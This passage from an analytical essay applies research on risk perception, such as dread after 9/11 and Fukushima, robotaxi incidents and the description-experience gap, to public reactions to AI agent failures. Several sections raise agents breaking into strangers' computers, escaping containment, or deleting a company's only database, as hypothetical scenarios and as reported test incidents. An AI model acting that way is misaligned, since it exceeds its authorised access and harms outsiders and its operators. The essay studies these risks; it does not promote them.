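He then compared fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000, allowing for the slightly higher level of early 2001. There were 317 more fatal crashes than expected in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 more in the first nine months of 2002. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average:

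(317 + 1,188) × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 deaths

That is about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes. Crashes and traffic both returned to their earlier levels after a year.

Su and colleagues objected in 2009 that Gigerenzer had not tested whether the changes in driving and road deaths were statistically significant, according to *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019). Since 1970, Americans had driven on average 2.91% more each month than in the same month a year earlier, so the growth after the attacks was quite normal. For the last three months of 2001, Su and colleagues found a significant increase in road deaths only in the Northeast, where people had not driven significantly more. They thought stress had made people there drive worse.

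Gigerenzer and a coauthor replied in 2012 with a state-by-state analysis. Miles driven per person had risen by 27.2 a month, compared with an average rise of 9.9 in the previous five years. The increase depended more on how many highways and cars a state had than on how close it was to New York, and deaths increased most where driving did. This counts against stress as the whole explanation. After allowing for time trends, weather and road conditions, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimated 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in total.

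Some people probably died because they or their drivers avoided flying, but the number is very uncertain. Blalock and colleagues' monthly estimate for late 2001 is nearly three times Gigerenzer's. After March 2002, traffic grew more slowly on rural interstates than on roads in general, which doesn't fit Gigerenzer's explanation. Some travelers may have avoided airports because of the new security checks rather than out of fear.

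Fear had different effects in other places. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found that Spaniards took fewer trains after bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, but that road deaths did not rise. They returned to the trains within about two months. Ayton and colleagues found that after the London bombings of July 2005, there were 7.1% fewer underground journeys than past trends predicted and 10.6% more cycling on the main roads. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists than expected were injured or killed, an increase of 15.4%. Car casualties did not rise, presumably because driving into central London was expensive and parking was scarce.

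In each case people avoided the frightening option, but the harm depended on what they used instead. The same would be true of agents. A company that stops using an agent after a scare might return the work to employees, who also sometimes delete the wrong files, or switch to a cheaper agent with weaker safeguards.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Travelers can change their minds the next week, but a government that closes a power station may not be able to reopen it. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany closed almost half of its nuclear capacity and decided to close the rest by 2022.

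Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of closing the reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output, then compared what happened with a simulated Germany that had kept its reactors running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, puts the resulting health costs at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An early version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year.

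The published study concludes that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident greatly to think the closures worthwhile. Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose a severe accident would cost €300 billion. The closures would have to prevent one every 100 years to be worth €3 billion a year, or one every 37 years or so to be worth €8 billion. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 15,000 years and had two accidents on something like that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have one about every 440 years:

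15,000 / (2 × 17) ≈ 441

Even so, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people may not know the costs and benefits, and that a reactor accident is easy to picture, especially for Germans who remember the fear after Chernobyl. By contrast, nobody can say which coal plant killed a particular patient with lung disease. Germany's anti-nuclear movement, strong since the 1970s, also contributed to the phase-out, and Fukushima gave it an opportunity. A country without such a movement might have reacted less.

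After the Fukushima accident, Japan suspended nuclear power generation, which made electricity more expensive and led the country to burn more fossil fuel. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi concluded that these changes led to more deaths than the evacuation of the area around the plant, according to *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, an article from the nuclear industry outlet World Nuclear News. The article adds that no deaths had been recorded as a direct result of the accident. The evacuation was also a response to the danger, so the comparison is between deaths from two of Japan's reactions to the accident. Some of the evacuation may well have been necessary, which is harder to say of a long nationwide shutdown.

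Support for nuclear power has since recovered in several countries. Deschenes reports that by 2022 South Korea had paused its phase-out over concerns about energy security, and the United States was funding plants at risk of closure. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Germany, however, closed its last three reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis.

This recovery may have happened without people fearing nuclear power any less, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine made imported gas look dangerous and so raised the benefit of nuclear power. It does show that a large enough benefit can outweigh dread, though that may take a decade or more. American travelers drove more for about a year, and Spaniards avoided trains for two months. Policies last much longer, since ending one requires a government to reverse a decision that voters may still like. If reactions to agents' failures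 follow this pattern, users will soon forget a frightening failure, but any law passed in response could remain for years.

### AI on the same scales

No published study seems to place AI agents on Slovic's full set of scales, though some cover part of it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), on Americans' support for AI regulation, measured perceived risk with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that AI or robots may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. Extinction and harm to future generations both belong to Slovic's dread factor. But the study averaged the four answers, so a person who fears extinction could get the same score as one who expects a chatbot to give them bad advice. None of the statements measures unfamiliarity. Another study, described in PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising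 ways people weigh AI's risks*, asked people how likely, risky and beneficial various AI scenarios seemed. This helps compare risks with benefits, but it doesn't separate dread from unfamiliarity either.

The best recent evidence on unfamiliarity is probably *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 24 scenarios based on publicly reported incidents, mostly about an imaginary chatbot, and gave them to 960 Americans. Participants knew a good deal about failures they could see in an answer, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as in how developers collected data or decided to release a product.

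Li and colleagues studied chatbots, but their result suggests how people may interpret an agent's mistakes. If an agent deletes a database, most people will notice the deletion, but fewer will ask who gave the agent the password to the live system or decided against a backup. If they blame the agent and not the arrangements around it, they will see the accident as stronger evidence about agents in general, and its signal value will be higher than an engineer would think reasonable.

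AI's position on the dread scale is less clear than talk of extinction suggests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action. They blame people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the warnings' lack of connection to their own lives. This would help explain why so few of the voters who expect AI to cause extinction make it a priority. But the warnings do not seem to crowd out other concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found in 2025 that people remained just as alert to AI's present harms after reading apocalyptic warnings. An event may move the public more than warnings about either extinction or present harms.

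### A deleted database and a break-in

Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a database belonging to the company using it, and the company goes out of business. Another agent, working for an AI developer, breaks into a stranger's computers, looks around and leaves without damaging anything. The deletion does far more harm, but the break-in scores worse on most of Slovic's ratings.

| | Deleted database | Break-in |
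|---|---|---|
| Control | The company could have limited the agent's access | The stranger had no control over the agent |
| Consent | The company chose to use an agent | The stranger did not |
| Fairness | The company gets the savings and bears the loss | The developer benefits and the stranger bears the risk |
| Potential for catastrophe | Limited to the systems the agent can reach | Similar agents might enter many systems at once |
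| Visibility | Obvious almost immediately | Possibly unnoticed for weeks |
| Novelty | People have deleted databases for decades | Machines that choose their own way in are new |

The break-in should also have the higher signal value, which a simple model can show. Suppose people think there is a 99% chance that a developer's agents are well contained and break out only once in 10 million tasks, and a 1% chance that they are badly contained and break out once in 10,000. On average, they expect a break-in about once in 910,000 tasks. The developer then runs 1,000 tasks and reports a break-in. That had about a 0.01% chance of happening with well-contained agents and a 9.5% chance with badly contained ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agents are badly contained is now

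(0.01 × 0.095) / (0.01 × 0.095 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

People should now expect a break-in about once in 11,000 tasks, roughly 80 times as often as they had thought. If they already knew from long records that agents delete a database about once in 100,000 tasks, one more deletion would hardly change their estimate. The size of the jump depends on the numbers chosen, but an event that people believed nearly impossible will generally change their estimate more than one they expected.

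The break-in should therefore alarm the public more, even though it did less damage. Polls taken around the 2026 break-ins support this prediction only weakly, since overall opinion of AI barely moved. But a question about AI as a whole may be too general to detect alarm about agents. Another explanation, based on Kasperson and colleagues' model, is that the information was not very dramatic. The incidents happened during tests, and they seem to have left few victims the public could picture. A break-in that shut down a hospital would be a much better test of the prediction.

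A deleted database could also become frightening if it harmed people outside the company, such as patients who never agreed to the risk of losing their medical records. If a defect in one popular model deleted a thousand companies' databases in a week, people would probably stop thinking of deletion as an ordinary business mistake.

### Whether dread is a mistake

The case against acting on dread is that it can increase expected deaths. Suppose one technology kills ten people a year in separate accidents, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 5,000 people at once. The second kills five people a year on average, half as many as the first. Most people will probably fear the second more, and a government that follows public opinion and replaces the second with the first will cause five extra deaths a year on average. This is roughly what Jarvis and colleagues think happened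 in Germany. A regulator can make the same mistake with safety spending by concentrating on spectacular break-ins when routine deletions do much more damage.

However, the calculation depends on knowing that the chance is 1 in 1,000. If experts think that it could equally well be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is

(50 + 5 + 0.5) / 3 = 18.5 deaths a year

The frightening technology is then the more dangerous one, because the true chance of disaster could be ten times higher or lower than the original estimate, and the higher chance would add 45 expected deaths while the lower would remove only 4.5. People who dread a new hazard that could do enormous damage may be responding sensibly to how little anyone knows about it. This defense of dread is stronger for agents in 2026 than it was for reactors in 2011, which had been operating for decades.

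Dread also reflects concerns about fairness that a death count leaves out. Starr noticed that people accept far less risk when they have not chosen it, and a stranger whose computers an agent enters has a stronger complaint than a company that gave an agent access to its own files. But lack of consent can't justify every fear. Germans did not agree to breathe more coal smoke any more than they agreed to nuclear risk, so consent gives little reason to prefer coal to nuclear power.

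Kasperson and colleagues go further and argue that there is no "true" risk to compare with the public's distorted one, because lost trust and economic disruption are real consequences of an accident. A company or government should plan for those consequences. But if fear counts toward a technology's danger, a campaign that frightens people makes the technology more dangerous without changing how it works, and it becomes hard to say that any fear is excessive. It seems better to count the effects of fear separately.

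Fear of agents is therefore a good reason to demand investigation, independent testing and limits on what agents can access, at least while the odds of catastrophic failure are so uncertain, but it is a worse reason to ban them from a task without checking how often people or older software fail at it.

Dread is also likely to affect agents differently from planes. An anxious traveler could avoid flying, but someone who fears that an agent will break into their computers can't protect themselves by refusing to use agents. They have to ask a government or a court to restrain the people who use them. Dread will therefore probably have little effect on how much autonomy companies give agents for internal work. It could have a large effect on the rules for agents that can reach outsiders, especially after a break-in with visible victims, and those rules may well remain after the fear fades.

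## Stricter standards for machines: the record of robotaxis

People may also be less willing to forgive an error by a machine than the same error by a person. If so, customers or regulators could still consider an agent too dangerous when it fails half as often as the employee it replaces, and deployment would have to wait for agents several times safer than people. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, are a good test of this because they are agents that act on the physical world, their worst failures happen in public, and the record of reactions to them and to earlier test cars goes back to 2018.

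### Losing confidence after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 people to find out when people abandon an algorithm that outperforms them. In the basic version, participants played business school admissions officers who read past students' applications and predicted each student's performance as a class percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, how their own turned out, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

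People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Participants who saw both sets of results were significantly less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen its results, even though 83% of those who saw both saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that made this comparison, the same was true even of those who had seen the model do better.

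Participants seem to have learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own. In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 if they had seen no forecasts and at 2.49 if they had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves, although their errors were larger than the model's.

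Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. This fits fairly well with the first experiment, in which participants also trusted the model more than themselves until they saw it make mistakes.

Algorithm aversion is harder to reconcile with how people use agents. Coding agents constantly make minor mistakes, as Tang and colleagues found, yet developers keep using them. One reason may be that developers can correct an agent's work, whereas the participants couldn't change the model's forecasts. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020), reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Neither a passenger nor a cyclist next to the car can adjust a robotaxi's steering, so robotaxis should face more of this aversion than coding agents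 do.

### How many times safer

Surveys about self-driving cars express the stricter standard as a number. If human drivers crash at one rate and a machine at a lower one, the machine is this many times as safe:

times as safe = human crash rate / machine crash rate = 1 / (1 − share of crashes avoided)

A car that avoids half of all crashes is therefore twice as safe, and one that avoids 90% is ten times as safe.

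Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven cars. The respondents lived in Tianjin, China, and chose from four answers, ranging from "never accept" to "fully accept", according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018). For each kind of car, the researchers fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of that risk. They then compared the risks that the same share of people would accept from each kind of car.

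Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of people to tolerate them. On that basis, ASIS's *Risks of the New Ride* puts the acceptable death rate for self-driving cars at about three to five per 100,000 people a year, compared with about 17.4 for road crashes worldwide today. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk around a hundred times lower than today's, which is closer to what Britain's HSE would call broadly acceptable. Liu warned in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that a single survey was not conclusive.

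In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 Americans to find out why people make such demands. They asked half of the respondents how safe a self-driving ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same question about a car with a human driver. In the first study, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At high safety levels, people were also less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver.

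Respondents also had a flattering view of their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves higher demanded more from a self-driving car. This view is partly reasonable, because a few very bad drivers can raise the average crash rate a lot. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other nine-tenths would crash at 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 56% of the average rate. For them, a car 10% safer than average would be more dangerous than their own driving.

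The second study avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves among all US drivers. The median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of them, which can't be right for a representative sample. In the third study, the researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. These participants ranked themselves about 12 points lower and relaxed their safety standard for a human driver, but their standard for a self-driving car barely fell. On average across the study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

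All of these answers concern hypothetical cars, and riders may be less demanding when a cheap one is actually available. The surveys are therefore more reliable as evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard than as a measure of how strict that standard is.

### The case against waiting

A strict standard can lead to more deaths if it delays a technology that is already somewhat safer than people. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). As Shariff and colleagues summarize it, they compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They estimated that over 30 years, early introduction would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting for near-perfect cars, because the cars would start saving lives sooner and their time on real roads would help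 developers improve them faster.

A simplified example shows how much depends on the faster improvement. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018. Suppose self-driving cars took over a quarter of the driving, on which people would cause 9,250 deaths a year. Cars that were 10% safer would save 925 lives a year, and cars that were 90% safer would save 8,325. If developers waited, they would need ten years to reach 90%. If they launched now, they would learn faster and reach it in seven. Over the decade, launching now would save

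7 × 925 + 3 × 8,325 = 31,450 lives

Nearly four-fifths of these come from reaching 90% three years early. If real-world driving didn't speed up improvement, launching early would save only 9,250.

The example also shows the main weakness of the argument. In each of the first seven years, self-driving cars would kill more than 8,000 people, and the public would see those deaths but not the 925 people the cars saved. Shariff and colleagues worry that a premature launch could create lasting distrust. If a backlash led to a ban longer than the ten-year wait, each further year would add 8,325 deaths. Kalra and Groves are probably right about the lives at stake, but a government that followed their advice would need a public willing to tolerate thousands of deaths caused by machines.

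Distrust could be worse if companies had promised safety. Shariff and colleagues describe research by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of being harmed by things that are supposed to protect us. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm.

### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise the car but was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board also criticized Uber's safety culture.

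Uber stopped all its tests immediately after the fatal crash, and Arizona's governor barred them in the state about a week later. The company resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Uber could hardly have hidden the crash, since the police investigated it at once and released video of it. The death alone was enough to stop the tests, although the company's heavy losses probably had more to do with the sale.

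The year before the crash, Shariff and colleagues listed overreaction to accidents as one of three psychological obstacles in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017). In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car did rise, from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, but it was down to 61% by early 2025. Fear did not keep the technology out of Arizona, where Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a commercial service in the Phoenix suburbs less than nine months after Herzberg's death, at first with employees at the wheel.

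On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her as well. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and tried to show them video, but did not mention the dragging. The company kept running its service for three weeks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. A law firm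 Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and thought a bad internet connection might have kept officials from seeing the whole video. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

That fine was trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had lost more than a year by then, while Waymo had continued to operate in San Francisco.

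The DMV might have suspended Cruise for the dragging alone, even after a full and immediate account. But the concealment gave the regulator a reason to doubt everything else the company told it, and a software update could not remove that doubt. A death in Dallas in August 2026 offers a rough comparison. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The order of events was much the same as in the Cruise accident and the outcome was worse, yet Waymo was still carrying passengers in 15 cities that November. The comparison can't separate the effect of the dragging from that of the concealment, because the Dallas case seems to have involved neither a long dragging nor a dispute about what Waymo had disclosed. But it suggests that involvement in a terrible accident is not enough to end a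 service.

Tesla discloses less than Waymo about its robotaxi service, which is newer. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and offered some rides without one from January 2026. In its early crash reports to the federal regulator, Tesla withheld the descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information. This is legal and different from misleading regulators, but it makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether a crash was due to the robotaxi's poor driving or bad luck.

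### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

By now, Waymo has driven far enough for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo (2026) reports on more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. Compared with people driving in the same areas, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any injury, whoever was at fault. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Converted into multiples, Waymo's results compare well with the standards discussed above:

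| Standard or record | Crashes avoided | Times as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict standard in Kalra and Groves | 10% | 1.1 |
| What people in Tianjin would tolerate | 75–80% | 4–5 |
| Waymo, crashes with any injury | 82% | 5.6 |
| Strictest standard in Kalra and Groves | 90% | 10 |
| Waymo, crashes with serious or fatal injuries | 94% | 17 |

The Tianjin respondents were judging the risk of death, and even 220 million miles provide little evidence about deaths alone. At the US average of roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only two or three deaths over that distance. Waymo was adding about 50 million miles a quarter by October 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, each further billion miles would take five years.

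California restricted Waymo despite these statistics. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

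Waymo said that the incident on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV was reacting to the danger and the repeated incidents. A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents on May 18 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). In June, the company had recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, CBS News reported. Such a recall usually means a software update, so the cars needn't leave the road for long.

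The ban is consistent with Waymo's safety figures, which compare its cars with human drivers on surface streets and don't cover freeways. The DMV let the service continue on those streets, where Waymo's record was good, and banned it from freeways because it had evidence of a defect there. Waymo can return to freeways if it shows that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This looks like a sensible way to restrict an agent, though the DMV did it only after a second round of failures.

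Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over two defects, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the company was still developing a remedy for the freeway problem.

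Federal regulators also doubt whether one of Waymo's earlier remedies worked. In 2025, the company updated its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine the result because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update could still have reduced the rate of violations, because the later incidents accumulated over almost a year and a great many miles.

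| Event | Physical harm | Who limited the service | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | One death | Uber, then Arizona's governor | The crash |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | California's DMV, then Cruise, then General Motors | The dragging and the misleading account of it; General Motors cited cost and competition |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026 | No reported collisions | Nobody so far, though NHTSA is investigating | Doubts about the software update |
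| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | No injuries on Highway 101 | California's DMV, then Waymo in other states | Repeated failures after corrective measures |

Riders were not among those who limited a service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far. That was four months after the construction-zone incidents in May. Hubbard describes the summer in between as sluggish. The incidents may have scared some riders away, or fewer people may have wanted a robotaxi while Waymo had paused freeway rides and long trips took longer, but the effect was brief in either case.

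Insurers did not visibly force any of these companies off the road either. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026. They kept financing it after the June recall, with a $5 billion loan in October, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026). The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). If Alphabet becomes unwilling to cover such losses, Waymo could end as Cruise did, for reasons that have little to do with tolerance for accidents.

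The robotaxi record suggests that customers of autonomous agents will keep buying a useful service even after other people have accidents with it, and that regulators will impose most of the limits. The record is weaker evidence about software agents, which rarely need a permit. The DMV could remove Waymo from freeways in six days because Waymo needed the DMV's permission to drive on them. Nobody has comparable power over a company that gives an agent access to its own servers.

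### Errors that people would not make

The strict treatment of robotaxis may depend more on how they fail than on how often. Most human drivers would have stopped for the police on Interstate 280, and a driver who had just hit a pedestrian would probably have checked where she was before moving the car. Errors that few people would make have a high signal value, which a good average safety record does little to reduce.

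Machine errors are also more likely than human ones to occur together. If one person misreads a closure sign, the driver behind may still read it correctly, but Waymo's cars share their software, and three of them entered the same closure. In some ways, a fleet is more like a single driver with thousands of cars. A licensing authority would not let someone who kept entering construction zones keep driving just because other drivers crash more. But with shared software, one good update corrects every car at once, whereas people have to learn separately.

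Office work has a similar problem. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), experienced professionals compared work by AI models with work by human experts, without being told which was which. The tasks came from 44 occupations and took the experts almost seven hours on average. The professionals preferred the work of GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, to the expert's in 39% of comparisons.

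Other experts then rated the severity of GPT-5's failures, the cases it had lost to the human. Most often they found the work acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% of the failures were catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. Insulting a customer would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here, so the share of irreversible disasters was presumably smaller.

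The 3% is a share of failures, not of all tasks. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, so the share of all its work that was catastrophic was at most about

0.03 × 0.61 ≈ 1.8%

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models may do better. The researchers did not grade the human experts' work on the same scale, so we can't conclude from the figure that people make fewer catastrophic mistakes. They also acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out the cost of such mistakes.

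A rough calculation shows how much that omission could matter. An expert's work cost $361 per task on average, and GPT-5's cost less than a dollar. If 1.8% of its work was catastrophic, and people's mistakes and GPT-5's lesser ones cost nothing, then using it without review would save money only as long as the average catastrophe cost less than about $20,000:

$361 / 0.018 ≈ $20,000

An expert review cost $86. Under the rule Xu and colleagues propose, a review that caught every catastrophe would be worth paying for if the average catastrophe cost more than about $4,800. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that, while an insult to a customer usually would not. The same model could therefore be used without review in one job but need a reviewer in another, even if it matched people's average quality in both.

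## Learning from experience when failures are rare

Companies that use software agents have no accident record like Waymo's to consult, so their employees learn how dangerous an agent is mostly by working with it. They learn a lot about everyday mistakes but very little about rare, severe failures, because most users never see one. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) distinguishes between learning about risk from experience and learning about it from descriptions, such as warnings, and considers both imperfect. When failures are rare, experience is usually more reassuring than descriptions.

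### Reading the odds and sampling them

The description-experience gap is the finding that people give rare events more weight when they are told the odds than when they learn the odds from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) demonstrated it with 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Half of the students read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The others could click two buttons on a screen as often as they liked, and each click showed a random outcome from that button's gamble, with no money at stake. Everyone then chose one gamble from each pair to play for real money, at two cents a point.

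Each student faced three of the six pairs below. The first column gives the option with the better average result.

| Better option on average | Other option | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose the better option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
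| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third pair is most like a decision about an agent, where a user can pay a small, certain cost for a review or skip it and risk a large loss. Most students who knew the odds took the certain loss, but most of those who had sampled the gambles took the risk. In the first pair, the rare event is winning nothing, and the students who had sampled the gambles were again less deterred by it.

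Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically clicked about 15 times, or seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. In the third pair, all 12 students who had seen fewer large losses than expected chose to risk one, compared with six of the other 13. The students also gave more weight to what they had seen last. The second half of their clicks predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half 59%.

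Hertwig and colleagues think the gap could explain some disagreements between parents and doctors. A parent may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure but also remembers years of vaccinations without a seizure. A company's security staff, who read incident reports, might similarly disagree with engineers who watch an agent work all day.

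The gap is usually smaller than it was in Haifa. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and much smaller or almost absent when both were risky. So it should matter more to a user deciding whether to pay for a review, which has a certain cost, than to a manager choosing between an agent and an employee, either of whom might cause a disaster.

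*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) discusses Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's 2006 objection that people who see too few rare events may be responding sensibly to a misleading sample. If this were the whole explanation, developers could close the gap by publishing failure rates. Wulff and colleagues agree that small samples are the largest cause. But when experimenters reduced or removed the sampling error, for instance by making people draw 100 times, an average gap of 14.8 points remained. The results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, and some methods had side effects, so the average is only a rough guide.

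Even people who know the odds can become less cautious with practice. In other experiments, people repeatedly chose between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first but switched to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. A user who reads a warning about agents and then has a good first week may well become less cautious too.

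### How long a clean record must be

The rare events in the Haifa experiment had odds of between 1 in 40 and 1 in 5. Severe failures by agents are probably much rarer, and a user needs a correspondingly longer record to rule them out. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a user needs so many clean tasks that an agent failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of producing them:

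(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 / *p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Applied to the $2 agent, whose user runs 10,000 tasks a year and would lose $100,000 in a failure, it gives these limits:

| Tasks without a failure | Time for one user | Failure rate the user can't rule out | Expected loss per task at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
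| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 1 in 333 | $300 |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 1 in 3,333 | $30 |
| 150,000 | 15 years | 1 in 50,000 | $2 |
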